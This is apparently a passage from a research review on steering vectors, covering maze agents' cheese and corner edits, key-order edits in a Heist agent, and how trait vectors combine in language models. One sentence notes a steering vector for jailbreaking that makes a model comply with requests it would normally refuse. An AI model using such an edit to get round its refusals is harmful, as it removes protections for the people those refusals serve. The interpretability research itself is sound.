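Turner concludes that the attraction is easy to adjust, with 0.5 times the vector adding a little and one or two times the vector adding a lot. Mini and colleagues write that tuning the coefficient made no appreciable difference for either vector. The results in seed 0 support fine control only up to about β = 1. At β = 20, the vector pushes the mouse away from the corner. If the later layers responded linearly, it would push the mouse towards the corner twenty times as hard as at β = 1.

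The vector fields make it hard to tell where the response stops being linear. Suppose the mouse can only go up or down, and β = 1 raises the log-odds of up over down from 0 to 4. The arrow is then 0.96 long. At β = 5, a linear response would raise the log-odds to 20 but lengthen the arrow only to 1.00, so it would look almost the same as if the log-odds had stayed at 4.

### Using the vector in other mazes

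The vector from seed 0 also sends the mouse to the corner in seed 2. In seed 28 it makes the mouse go up and then right, without quite reaching the corner. Mini and colleagues report that top-right vectors often transfer between mazes, whereas cheese vectors usually don't.

This difference would make sense if each vector represents something at a particular place in the image. The cheese is in a different place in almost every maze, but the extreme top-right corner is always in the same place in mazes of the same size. One of Turner's failed transfers fits this explanation. When he added the vector from seed 1's 3×3 maze in seed 60's much larger maze, the mouse navigated competently to the centre. If a 3×3 maze sits in the middle of the image, surrounded by walls, its top-right corner is close to where the centre of a larger maze would be.

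Researchers could test this by shifting the vector's values a few positions within each channel's 16×16 grid. If the mouse's destination shifted too, the vector would mark a location, much like an edit to a cheese-tracking channel. If the mouse still went to the top right, the vector would represent something closer to a general tendency to go there.

### Why subtracting it does nothing

Subtracting the top-right vector had essentially no effect in seeds 0 and 2, although it should weaken the agent's pull toward the corner. Mini and colleagues found the same result at their 100 decision squares. The cheese vector, by contrast, works only when subtracted.

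At decision squares, part of the reason could be that the probability of the corner move is already too low to fall much further. The median probability of the cheese move is 0.81, so in half of the mazes the corner move starts with a probability of at most 0.19. But the vector fields also include squares where the mouse strongly favours the path to the top right, and the arrows there did not change either.

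Mini and colleagues suggest that the policy tracks the "priority" of going to the top-right corner and that the vector raises it, which explains why adding the vector works. But subtracting the vector should then lower the priority, so the failure of subtraction counts against this account.

In the comments on Turner's post, one reader proposed that the vector represents a path. In this view, adding the vector creates the illusion of a path to the corner, while subtracting it does nothing because the network wasn't representing a path there. Another reader objected that the network presumably uses such a representation to compute how attractive the top right is, and that subtracting this attraction should have an effect whether or not there is a path. This reader thought the disagreement was about whether the middle layer contains the path or the attraction.

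The objecting reader suggested trying the edit in later layers, which are more likely to contain the attraction itself. If they do, subtraction should start to work there. Turner recalled that the cheese vector had given good results only at the middle layer, so a later layer might not yield a usable vector. As an easier experiment, the reader proposed checking which activations correlate with the distance to the top-right-most square the mouse can reach.

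The vector's effect in its own maze favours the first reader's view. On many squares, adding the vector has exactly the same effect as drawing a corridor, which changes what the network sees. Subtracting it doesn't correspond to any such change, because the original maze already has walls where the corridor would be.

### Both vectors at once

Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same forward pass, both at normal strength. An appendix shows vector fields for each edit alone and for the two combined. Subtracting the cheese vector makes the mouse ignore the cheese, adding the top-right vector makes it head for the top-right corner, and combining the edits produces both effects.

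There is no other published evidence on the joint edit. Mini and colleagues do not report how many mazes they tried it in or give action probabilities for it. The caption and discussion of their plot for 100 mazes cover each vector only on its own and refer to the appendix for the joint edit. The evidence for combining the vectors is therefore a visual comparison, without the measurement at 100 forks that they made for each vector alone.

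Turner also illustrates the joint edit with vector fields and writes in the caption that different vectors have "roughly additive effects". Elsewhere in the post he is more careful, calling the effects "seemingly" additive and the control over the agent's goals limited but substantial. A heading in the later paper's appendix is more cautious: the two vectors "sometimes do not destructively interfere".

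These are very different claims. If one edit lowers the log-odds of cheese over corner by 5 and the other by 2, their effects are additive only if both edits together lower the log-odds by 7. A drop of 5.5 or 10 would also fit the paper's heading, because neither edit would have cancelled the other. "Sometimes" also allows for mazes where the vectors interfere, but Mini and colleagues neither show any nor estimate how common they are.

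They were surprised that the vectors didn't interfere, but there is a simple reason why they might not. The cheese vector is zero outside a patch around the cheese, and the top-right vector is zero outside a patch around the new corridor. If the cheese is at least about 16 squares from the corridor, horizontally or vertically, these patches don't overlap, so the two edits change different activations. On the starting square, the result is

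A(m, c, start) − v + w = A(m′, ∅, start)

The network's output is then exactly what it would be for a picture of the opened maze without cheese. The same is true on every other square far enough from both the cheese and the corridor. On these squares, the joint experiment shows only that a mouse with no cheese and an open path to the corner goes to the corner. Any interaction between the edits would have to arise in the later layers, and we can't tell from the mouse's route whether one does.

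### Why the pictures cannot settle the question

At a decision square, both edits favour the corner move. Subtracting the cheese vector brings the probability of the cheese move close to zero, so adding the top-right vector as well can't lower it much further. Suppose the cheese move has probability 0.80 and the corner move 0.16 without any edit, 0.03 and 0.93 with the cheese vector subtracted, and 0.48 each with the top-right vector added. The log-odds of cheese over corner are then +1.61, −3.43 and 0. Calculating the interaction contrast, which is zero if the effects add, also requires the log-odds with both edits applied.

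| Effect of the top-right vector when the cheese is hidden | Log-odds with both edits | Probability of the cheese move | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.43 | 0.03 | +1.61 |
| Same as with cheese | −5.04 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Twice as large as with cheese | −6.65 | 0.001 | −1.61 |

The three cases would look the same in a vector field, but the team could have distinguished them by recording log-odds.

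The contrast can also be written as

I = [L(both) − L(cheese subtracted)] − [L(top-right added) − L(neither)]

The first bracket is the effect of the top-right vector when the cheese is hidden, and the second is its effect when the cheese is visible. Researchers could therefore leave out the cheese vector and add the top-right vector to mazes with and without cheese in the image. This would avoid the errors that the cheese vector introduces when the mouse is close to the cheese. They could also replace the top-right vector with a real corridor, so that all four conditions would be ordinary images. That would test whether the effects of the cheese and the corridor add up, but the result would apply to the two influences only if the corridor affects nothing but the corner pull.

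### Edits that pull in opposite directions

If the two edits push in opposite directions, an interaction would be visible even in probabilities. Suppose the log-odds of the mouse choosing the cheese over the corner start at +1, one edit raises them by 2 and the other lowers them by 2. If the effects add, the log-odds return to +1, which is a probability of 0.73. An interaction contrast of +1.5 would bring the log-odds to +2.5 and the probability to 0.92, while a contrast of −1.5 would bring them to −0.5 and 0.38.

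A researcher could do this with the two vectors by adding both, so that one favours the cheese and the other the corner, or by subtracting both. But each combination includes an edit that does almost nothing by itself, so additive composition predicts that the joint effect will equal the effect of the other edit alone. That result could simply mean that the weak edit never has any effect.

The edit to channel 55 could be a better influence to test against the top-right vector. In a maze without cheese, a researcher could use it to draw the mouse into a side branch while adding the top-right vector to draw it to the corner. Both edits attract the mouse, as this test requires, and their strengths can be tuned so that it takes each route about half the time. Neither Turner nor Mini and colleagues report such an experiment.

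A reader of Turner's post suggested a more thorough test. Let f(h) be the network's output for activations h, and let

diff(s, t) = f(h + s·v + t·w) − f(h)

be the effect of adding the cheese vector v at strength s and the top-right vector w at strength t. The reader interpreted Turner's claim as diff(s, t) = diff(s, 0) + diff(0, t). If f is the log-odds of cheese over corner, the left side minus the right side is the interaction contrast. On the reader's understanding, the equation holds roughly when s is negative, t is positive and neither is too large. The reader was surprised that the behaviour seemed to change abruptly at zero and wanted to know where else the equation holds.

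Measuring every combination of nine values of s and nine of t at 100 decision squares would take 8,100 forward passes, a small computation for a network of this size. The results would show whether the effects add over a wide range or only at the strengths the team used, and whether the abrupt change at zero is real. Both are unclear because the published results mainly compare −1, 0 and +1.

### What Turner could not explain

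Turner ended his account of the experiments by listing what puzzled him, including the apparently additive effects and the failure of each vector in one direction. He also did not understand why the edits left the network's other computations intact, since they might produce activations unlike any that occur normally. At normal strength, many of the edited activations are the same as those for a real image of a slightly different maze. This does not explain the roughly reasonable behaviour at β = 10, which also puzzled him, because no real corridor would change the activations by ten times the usual amount.

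Turner also wondered why differences between activations for different images are useful in a nonlinear network. One reader pointed to evidence from a network trained on the board game Othello, and from earlier work on convolutional networks, that networks represent many things as directions in their activations. If so, adding a direction is a sensible way to edit what a network represents, but this doesn't imply that the effects on the action logits add up.

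Another reader thought ReLUs could explain the mixture of smooth and abrupt effects. They speculated that networks switch between several roughly linear ways of representing things, and that a very large vector takes the network to a region where none of them applies. This would fit the breakdown at β = 20, but it doesn't predict how strong the vector must be for the breakdown to start.

The transfer between mazes puzzled Turner because he expected information about wanting to reach the corner to be mixed with information about the walls. A reader replied that transfer makes sense if the vector helps choose between circuits or sets how much weight each one gets. The vector would then act on context gates. If it changed the gates of both influences, the contrast could differ from zero even though the network adds the influences.

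Turner saw the joint result as a reason for optimism about steering language models. Three readers put the chance that successful edits to language models would also combine at 60%, 70% and 80%. Turner calculated that n vectors that combine cleanly would allow at least 2ⁿ configurations, or about 5ⁿ if each could be added strongly or weakly, subtracted strongly or weakly, or left out. Two such vectors would give 25 configurations, but the two maze vectors give far fewer because each works in only one direction.

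The reader who answered 70% also suggested that the top-right vector changes the agent's perception rather than its values. In the reader's deliberately simple model, the agent values positions with a high x + y, measured from the bottom left, and gets a bonus of 10 for the cheese. The vector makes the agent believe that a corridor leads to a higher position. Suppose the cheese is worth 40 in total, the best position elsewhere is worth 38, and the imagined corridor raises that to 44. The agent goes to the cheese with no edit and to the top right with either edit or both. If it chooses like the planner that compares bids, with log-odds of 4 for the winning option, the contrast is +8. The vectors would work both separately and together, as in the published pictures, even though their effects on the log-odds are far from additive.

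## Maze agents trained differently, and an agent with several targets

Nearly all the experiments so far used the n=5 network. Langosco and colleagues' 14 other networks differ only in the size of the cheese region. Turner had avoided looking at results from these networks so that he could test his own predictions.

Before trying the cheese vector on the 14 agents, Turner gave an 80% chance that it would "visibly, obviously" work on at least 7 of them, meaning that it would greatly reduce the number of arrows pointing to the cheese in mazes where the agent normally went there. His prediction was too pessimistic, because subtracting the vector worked on nearly all of them. The n=1 agent never goes out of its way for cheese, so the subtraction has nothing to remove. The n=2 agent rarely does, which makes its result ambiguous. In seed 16, subtracting the vector changed the agent's behaviour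 only on the square next to the cheese.

The result was less clean for the n=14 agent, which normally heads for the cheese from the far side of the maze but weakly avoids it after the subtraction. Turner suggests that a smaller coefficient might work better, but it would make the edit less accurate on the starting square, where only the normal coefficient removes the cheese exactly. The subtraction may remove too much on other squares, or the arrows may point away from the cheese only because the corner lies in that direction. Deleting the cheese from the image would show which explanation is right.

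Adding the vector can increase cheese-seeking in the n=6 agent but fails to do so in the n=5 agent. The two agents have identical layers, so the architecture alone can't explain this failure. It must come from the weights the n=5 agent learned.

Turner's comparison relies on vector fields and covers only the cheese vector. The evidence that the cheese vector combines with a top-right vector still comes from the n=5 network.

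### The regression in thirteen networks

Mini and colleagues also repeated their regression on the networks with n=3 to n=15, using about 550 mazes for each network. The fourth column below is the sum of the two coefficients for the distance between the decision square and the cheese.

| n | Decision square to cheese, in steps | Decision square to cheese, straight line | Sum of these two | Cheese to top-right square, straight line |
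|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.681 | 0.000 | −0.681 | −1.935 |
| 4 | −0.276 | −0.476 | −0.752 | −1.438 |
| 5 | −0.348 | −0.745 | −1.093 | −1.278 |
| 6 | −1.606 | −0.324 | −1.930 | −1.361 |
| 7 | −1.087 | −0.208 | −1.295 | −1.670 |
| 8 | −0.759 | −0.606 | −1.365 | −1.833 |
| 9 | −0.933 | −0.112 | −1.045 | −1.943 |
| 10 | −1.051 | −0.040 | −1.091 | −2.075 |
| 11 | −1.102 | 0.000 | −1.102 | −1.212 |
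| 12 | −0.860 | 0.000 | −0.860 | −1.732 |
| 13 | −1.002 | −0.045 | −1.047 | −2.286 |
| 14 | −0.743 | +0.150 | −0.593 | −1.394 |
| 15 | −0.663 | −0.402 | −1.065 | −1.726 |

The number of steps to the cheese and the cheese's distance from the corner have negative coefficients in all 13 networks. The straight-line distance to the cheese has a coefficient of zero in three networks, a positive one in n=14, and a very small one in n=10 and n=13. The zeros come from the method, which penalises large coefficients and drops a distance that adds too little to the predictions. When two distances are closely correlated, the method may keep one and drop the other even if both matter.

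The n=5 row shows how uncertain the individual coefficients are. In the main regression, the same network's coefficient for steps was larger than its coefficient for straight-line distance, although the two summed to −1.093 in both samples. The combined effect is also clearly negative in the other networks, but the table gives little support for a separate effect of straight-line distance.

If the cheese attracts the mouse more when its position resembles its positions in training, a network trained with cheese in a larger region should be less sensitive to the cheese's distance from the corner. The last column of the table shows no such trend. The average coefficient is −1.59 for n=3 to n=8 and −1.77 for n=9 to n=15. This is some evidence against the explanation. However, logistic regression coefficients also become larger in magnitude when an agent's choices are less random, so their sizes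 are difficult to compare between networks.

### How much the networks have in common

In the discussion under Grietzer and Turner's regression analysis, Turner reports that cheese attracts the mouse locally in all the networks whose vector fields he inspected. Even the n=15 agent sometimes goes to the corner, although a 15×15 region covers many mazes entirely. Ulisse Mini retrained networks with the same architecture and found similar behaviour. Langosco and colleagues trained a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer, and it also learned to reach the cheese every time.

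The networks share an architecture, a training algorithm and a maze generator, so their results are not fifteen independent confirmations. The table also has only one network for each n, so a difference between two rows could come from the training region or from the random starting weights. The study of mazes with a yellow line in place of the cheese found that about 1 in 500 agents had learned their task in an unusual way, so a single network is probably typical.

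A reader argued that the mixture of goals is fragile and depends on narrow training. The reader expected that the agent would nearly always find the cheese if training had sometimes put it in the bottom-right corner too, or on 25 squares scattered across the maze. Turner thought the mixture would survive many slight changes to training, but that scattered squares could well produce a more general attraction to cheese. The maze in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* would suit a test of this, because one of the paper's procedures for changing a maze moves the cheese to a random square with probability α and otherwise puts it in a fixed corner. Researchers can therefore control how often the agent sees cheese elsewhere.

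Turner and a reader also disagreed about DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and uses it to train a policy. The reader would have bet at even odds that an agent trained this way would get the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by that result, but he expected the cheese vector to work if the policy network had the same architecture. Neither reported running the experiment.

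### Choosing between two objects

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) varied the training much more. They trained 298 agents in 8×8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one goal throughout, and others had two in succession. Some mazes contained a second object that earned no reward.

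Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, running each pair 100 times. In most of these mazes, training had not determined which object the agent should prefer.

They gave each object a score V and predicted the choice between objects A and B with

log-odds of A over B = V(A) − V(B)

In this model, each object has a score for how strongly it attracts the agent, and that score stays the same whatever the object competes with. If A beats B with log-odds of 1 and B beats C with log-odds of 2, A should beat C with log-odds of 3, or a probability of 0.95. This is additive composition applied to the outcomes of whole runs instead of single moves. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of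 the remaining pairs.

This shows that the agents' preferences are mostly consistent, but it is a weak test of whether influences add, because accuracy is as coarse a measure here as in the regression on the maze agent. Each result also averages over many mazes, which could hide a context gate. For example, an object that attracts the agent strongly when near and not at all when far away would still get a single score.

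Brown and Young also tested whether an object's score is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. They compared predicted and observed outcomes using the KL divergence, which is zero for perfect predictions. It was 0.368 when they treated all outcomes as equally likely, 0.125 with the sum of colour and shape values, and 0.092 with a separate score for every object. The sum thus achieves about 88% of the improvement over equal probabilities that separate scores achieve. Some of the remaining gap must come from the greater flexibility of separate scores, which use 24 numbers per agent instead of 10 and were fitted to the same data.

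Brown and Young also built a model to predict preferences from an agent's training history, and compared it with a version that included interactions between pairs of features. The version with interactions did worse, with a mismatch of 0.161 against 0.151, but only the main model allowed training on one feature to change the value of another. Adding interactions to a model without this effect reduced the mismatch from 0.177 to 0.161. When they considered only which of the two objects the agent reached, interactions raised the share of correct predictions from 75.3% to 77.3% but slightly worsened the predicted probabilities. These results do not rule out interactions between colour and shape.

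Their data would allow a more direct test, because the objects combine colours and shapes systematically. If the features add up, then

V(red cross) − V(red ring) − V(blue cross) + V(blue ring) = 0

This is the interaction contrast for colour and shape, but Brown and Young report the overall fit instead. Even a contrast of zero would be evidence of additivity only for two features of one object. Those features pull the agent to the same square, whereas the cheese and the corner pull it to different squares.

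The study also suggests how one kind of reward could produce two tendencies. Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second. When both goals shared a feature, its value grew, and the new feature gained less value than it would have otherwise. In Brown and Young's model of learning, training raises the values of a goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed level.

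Suppose this level is 1.4 and all features are learned equally fast. Training on a red cross gives 0.7 to red and 0.7 to the cross shape. If the next goal is a red ring, red already supplies half of the required value. The remaining 0.7 is split equally between red and the ring shape, which brings red to 1.05 and the ring shape to 0.35. If the first goal had been a blue cross, red and the ring shape would each have reached 0.7.

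During the maze agent's training, cheese and a position near the top right always occurred together. Under the same rule, they would share the value, which is consistent with the agent having two tendencies. But Brown and Young did not study position as a feature, and they trained only one agent for each training history. They also observed only behaviour, so their results don't show whether the networks represent the features' values separately.

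### Keys in a fixed order

A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, summarised in a 2026 post, examined the internals of a network with several targets. The network plays Heist, another Procgen game, in which an agent collects up to three keys to open the locks between it and a gem. The locks force the agent to take the blue key first, then the green, then the red. The researcher trained a smaller variant of the maze agent, with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen, for about 800 million time steps. It learned to complete almost every level.

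To see which target the agent preferred, the researcher built a cross-shaped maze without locks and put a key or the gem in each of its four arms. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first in 93% of runs.

The researcher next looked for channels that represented particular targets. In a T-shaped maze, they recorded the network's activations at every step of one run, and repeated the recording with each of the three keys and the gem at the same spot. The same channels were active for all four targets, and their average activations rose and fell together during the run, with correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two of the later layers. But a channel's average might be consistently higher for one key than for another.

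This suggested adding the same number to every activation in a layer. The offset contains no information about where anything is in the maze, yet it changed which target the agent chose.

| Edited layer | Offset | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| Last convolutional layer | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| Last convolutional layer | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| Second convolutional layer | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
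| Second convolutional layer | +0.40 | Gem, 12% |

The agent still found its way through the maze, but at the largest offsets it more often collected nothing. The gem was easiest to select by editing the first layer, where the best offset made the agent choose it 50% of the time, compared with only 3% for the best offset in the last convolutional layer. The researcher found it hard to predict which offset would select which target.

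Steering towards or away from a target in the style of Mini and colleagues worked far less well. The summary gives no success rates for those attempts, so the size of the difference is unclear.

The results for the last convolutional layer are compatible with one additive term for each target. Suppose that the agent takes the green and red keys equally often in the 7% of unedited runs where it doesn't take the blue one, and that each unit of offset adds 1.26 to the log-odds of green over blue and subtracts 0.58 from those of red over blue. The agent then takes the green key 94% of the time at +4.8 and the red key 52% of the time at −5.8, as observed. Two adjustable numbers can always match two results, so this fit is not evidence of addition. But it predicts that the agent will take the green key in about 43% of runs at +2.4, and comparing such predictions with the rates at intermediate offsets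 would test whether the terms add.

### Regions still to be visited

The researcher explains the effect of the offsets by how activations change during a game. Within a channel, strongly negative activations follow the corridors that the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects a key, the values around that key rise to nearly zero. In one channel of the last convolutional layer, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 as the agent collected its targets. A positive offset makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. This does not explain why a negative offset leads the agent to the red key, and the researcher is unsure why it does.

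To test the explanation, the researcher set the activations in three arms of the cross to zero, a value within their normal range, and left the maze unchanged, with every arm open. The agent went to the fourth arm in every trial. It still avoided the edited regions when the researcher moved the keys and the gem to different arms, so the edit acts on places rather than particular targets.

Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels achieved this every time. Leaving out one of the 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%. Several channels therefore contribute, but success rates don't show whether their effects add up.

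The role of the negative values also depends on the operation that follows the edited layer. If that operation is a ReLU, −12.6 and zero have the same effect on everything after it. Setting a region to zero would then matter only because it removes the positive activations there. Editing the negative and positive values separately would show which of them mark a region as unvisited.

### One term for each goal

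The maze agent has channels that follow the cheese, which might suggest a cheese term that a researcher can turn up or down without changing anything else. The Heist agent doesn't have a separately adjustable term for each target, at least in its later convolutional layers. Sparse autoencoders trained on two of these layers found the same shared levels instead of a distinct signal for each target.

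If one channel represents several targets by different activation levels, steering vectors could fail to combine even if each works alone. Suppose a channel has the value 1 when the agent is seeking the blue key, 2 for green and 3 for red. The vector that changes blue to green is +1, and the vector that changes blue to red is +2. Adding both when the agent is seeking the blue key gives 4, which doesn't correspond to any target. The cheese and top-right vectors are less likely to interfere like this because they mostly change activations at different places.

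The targets' influences could still add up at the output, because later layers could convert the shared level into a separate contribution for each target and add these contributions to the logits. Editing the shared level would then change several contributions at once, so a researcher would need to edit a different layer to change just one.

The first layer may be a better place to try. It has separate detectors for each object, with five channels that each identify the blue key with over 90% accuracy, five for the red key and three for the gem. The next layers merge these signals. Probes could identify the current target with 97% accuracy in the second convolutional layer and 99% in the third, while the direction of the next move was easiest to read later, in the fully connected layers.

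Probe results like these should be compared with those of probes trained on the raw observations, because the keys still visible in the image already reveal which target is next. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a study of an agent in the survival game Craftax, made this comparison. The Heist probes failed to find the direction of movement in the last layer even though the agent moved competently, so a failed probe does not mean that the information is absent.

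The maze agent also has shared signals in its last convolutional layer, where *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* found channels that can point to either destination. Mini and colleagues found the cheese-tracking channels in the middle of their network, so the contrast between the two agents may partly reflect a difference between layers.

The games also reward different things. In Heist, the agent had to pursue one target at a time, and the keys it had already collected determined which. A context gate that opens only for the current target would suit this task perfectly, but it would leave almost no other influence to add to that target's. The agent's strong preference for the blue key, even when all targets are within reach, is therefore good evidence of context dependence but little evidence of how two active influences combine.

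The study covers one game and a compressed network, and most of its results come from a single point in training. The researcher also found the negative regions at other points in training, but the details of individual channels changed. The offsets produce combinations of activations that don't occur in normal play. In a related experiment, the researcher edited single positions in individual channels, and most of the values that redirected the agent were above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The researcher warns that such edits may work through a different mechanism than the network normally uses to choose a target.

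## Combining steering vectors in language models

Turner proposed the algebraic value-editing conjecture based on the maze results. It holds that simple differences between activations can deeply change many of a model's alignment-relevant properties without retraining. For example, a researcher could run a language model on prompts that elicit nice replies and prompts that elicit not-nice ones, subtract the second set of activations from the first to get a "niceness vector", and add that vector to later forward passes.

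Turner also hoped that researchers could mix such vectors freely, which is how he got his count of 2ⁿ configurations. This hope isn't part of the conjecture. A model could respond well to each vector alone and badly to every pair, so success with single vectors supports the conjecture but is little evidence about mixing.

Early in the project, Turner gave a 60% chance that edits of this kind could quickly remove or change influences on a language model's decisions, such as a tendency to be nice. He lowered this to 35% on 4 March 2023, after a few other vectors had failed in the maze agent. Five days later he raised it to 65% because of further results and related work. His estimate that the method would work on agents that play Atari games went from 50% to 30% to 80%. In 2024, he judged that the conjecture seemed true.

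### From GPT-2 to Llama 2

When Turner published the top-right vector, his team had already tried the idea on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Turner and colleagues described the method in 2023 under the name activation addition. In 2024, Rimsky, Turner and others used a variant, contrastive activation addition, to steer Meta's Llama 2. Both methods compute the vector δ in the same way, which *AutoLexSteer* (2026) gives in this form:

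δ = average of h(x) over positive prompts − average of h(x) over negative prompts

Here h(x) is the model's activations at one layer for prompt x. As in the maze agent, the researcher then adds a multiple of δ to the activations in later forward passes. Activation addition can use a single pair of prompts, while contrastive activation addition averages over large sets, such as harmful and harmless requests. Averaging removes much of what is specific to individual prompts, but it keeps any consistent difference between the two sets. If the positive prompts are also longer or have a different answer format, the vector may encode length or format instead of the intended concept. The cheese vector avoids this problem because the two images used to compute it differ only in the cheese.

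Steering has proved less reliable than early results suggested. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) links a vector's reliability to how clearly the positive and negative activations separate.

### Two traits that nearly add

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the four measurements needed for an interaction contrast. The researchers made a vector for each personality trait by prompting a model to display or suppress that trait. They then added the "inventive" and "nervous" vectors, separately and together. They probably did this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they used in related tests. Another language model scored the answers for each trait from 0 to 100.

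| Vectors added | Inventive score | Nervous score | Careless score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Interaction contrast | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

The effects add almost exactly, but this was an easy test because the two vectors mostly affect different traits. The nervous vector changes the inventive score by only 0.2 points, and vice versa. In the maze, by contrast, both edits change the balance between cheese and corner. The nearest equivalent in the language model is carelessness, which both vectors increase, although the inventive vector adds only 0.7 points.

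In another experiment, Feng and colleagues kept an "outgoing" vector at normal strength and varied the strength of a "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2. The extraversion score hardly changed, and they concluded that the two vectors act independently. But their agreeableness scores suggest that the vectors interact. Subtracting the compassionate vector lowered agreeableness from 91.0 to 85.3 in this experiment, but from 90.8 to 71.8 when they used that vector alone. If the two tests are comparable, the contrast is 85.3 − 91.0 − 71.8 + 90.8 = +13.3 points, and adding the outgoing vector cancelled most of the 19-point drop.

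Some of their vectors work in only one direction. The unsteered model already scores 96.1 for calmness. Adding the "calm" vector raises the score only to 96.6, while subtracting it lowers the score to 54.8. Adding the vector has little effect because the score has almost no room to rise, which is not why the cheese vector works in only one direction.

### Pairs that interfere

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at the highest strength they used. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its best score with one vector. In a dominant pair, one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other fell by more than 20 points. In a destructive pair, both fell by more than 20 points. They also separated "natural" traits, which the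 model already shows strongly and steering barely increases, from "steerable" traits, which start lower and respond to their vectors.

| Traits in the pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

The last row matters most for testing addition, because the vector for a natural trait has little effect to add. When each vector worked on its own, combining them kept both traits strong in only 29% of pairs.

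A trait's score can fall when a second vector is applied even if the two vectors' effects add. Suppose a model scores 40 for humour without steering, 90 with a humour vector and 10 with an anger vector. If the effects add, the score with both vectors is 60. This is 30 points below the score with the humour vector alone, so the pair could be classed as dominant. Zeng and colleagues' categories don't account for how each vector affects the other's trait, which is needed to calculate the interaction contrast.

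This explanation works less well for destructive pairs such as "angry" and "evil", whose vectors one would expect to support each other. Adding two vectors at full strength may push the activations so far that the model can no longer write properly. Similarly, the maze agent's behaviour broke down when Turner added 20 times the top-right vector.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, found evidence that combining two steering vectors weakens their effects and makes the text less coherent. They made 36 vectors for writing styles in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, and tuned each vector's strength so that the text stayed coherent. With one vector, the average trait score was about 76 for Qwen and 72 for Llama. When they added two vectors at their tuned strengths in different layers, the averages fell to 49.9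 and 53.0. Coherence fell to 40.5 and 47.7 out of 100, below the 75 they required of single vectors.

Scaling all vectors to the same length and averaging them kept the text more coherent but weakened the traits. In Qwen, one version of this method had a coherence score of 97.0 and an average trait score of only 36.5. Some of that loss must come from dilution, because each vector has half the total weight in an average of two and a quarter in an average of four. The average of four perpendicular vectors is also about 30% shorter than the average of two. This probably explains why coherence improved and the traits faded as Subbiah and colleagues averaged more vectors.

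Researchers disagree about how much the angle between two vectors matters. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that sums work reliably when the vectors are nearly perpendicular and less reliably when they point in more similar directions. One nearly perpendicular pair combined a vector for the output language with one for jailbreaking, which makes a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. In Zeng and colleagues' data, destructive pairs had the highest average cosine similarity, at 0.24. But dominant pairs averaged −0.02, which is close to perpendicular, although a mix of strongly similar and strongly opposed vectors could produce the same average. *ORBIT* (2026) points out that vectors also differ in length, so the longest can dominate the sum. This can happen even when the vectors are perpendicular.

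*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya et al., 2026) adds gates that adjust each vector's strength according to the model's current activations and the other edits. These gates steered models better than constant strengths did. Because the researchers trained the gates, this result doesn't show that the model has context gates of its own.

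### Measurements closer to the logits

A judge's score for a whole reply is very different from the log-odds of one action at a decision square. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) used a closer measure in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say certain statements, and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from its logits. They pushed it towards personas, such as a psychopathic one, in two ways, with a steering vector and with up to 128 example answers in the prompt.

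Bigelow and colleagues modelled the log-odds of the persona's answer as the sum of the model's initial leaning, which the vector shifts, and the evidence from the examples. Across five personas, their predictions for held-out steering strengths had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities. This supports addition in log-odds, although the correlation could be high even with moderate interactions. The experiment combines one vector with a change to the input, like adding the top-right vector in mazes with and without cheese, so it does not test combining two vectors.

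Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, studied larger combinations. They used sparse autoencoders to split a model's activations into features. For each prompt, they removed different subsets of the 16 most active features and measured the model's behaviour. They fitted a sum of individual effects to some subsets and tested it on others. In one case, subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the sum left only 2.2% of the variation unexplained.

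Interactions can be noticeable even when the remainder is this small. For example, two edits might lower the log-odds by 3 and 2 separately, but by 4 instead of 5 together. The interaction contrast is then +1, yet the best additive fit to the four conditions leaves only 2.9% of the variance unexplained.

The effects of removing features were also closer to additive than the effects of steering with them. In the removal tests, the additive model ranked combinations almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. When Ma and colleagues steered the model with combinations of features on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the correlation was only 0.587. Including interactions between pairs of features raised it to 0.779. Halving the size of the removals made their effects more additive in eight of nine settings, as one would expect if smaller edits trigger fewer nonlinear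 changes in the model.

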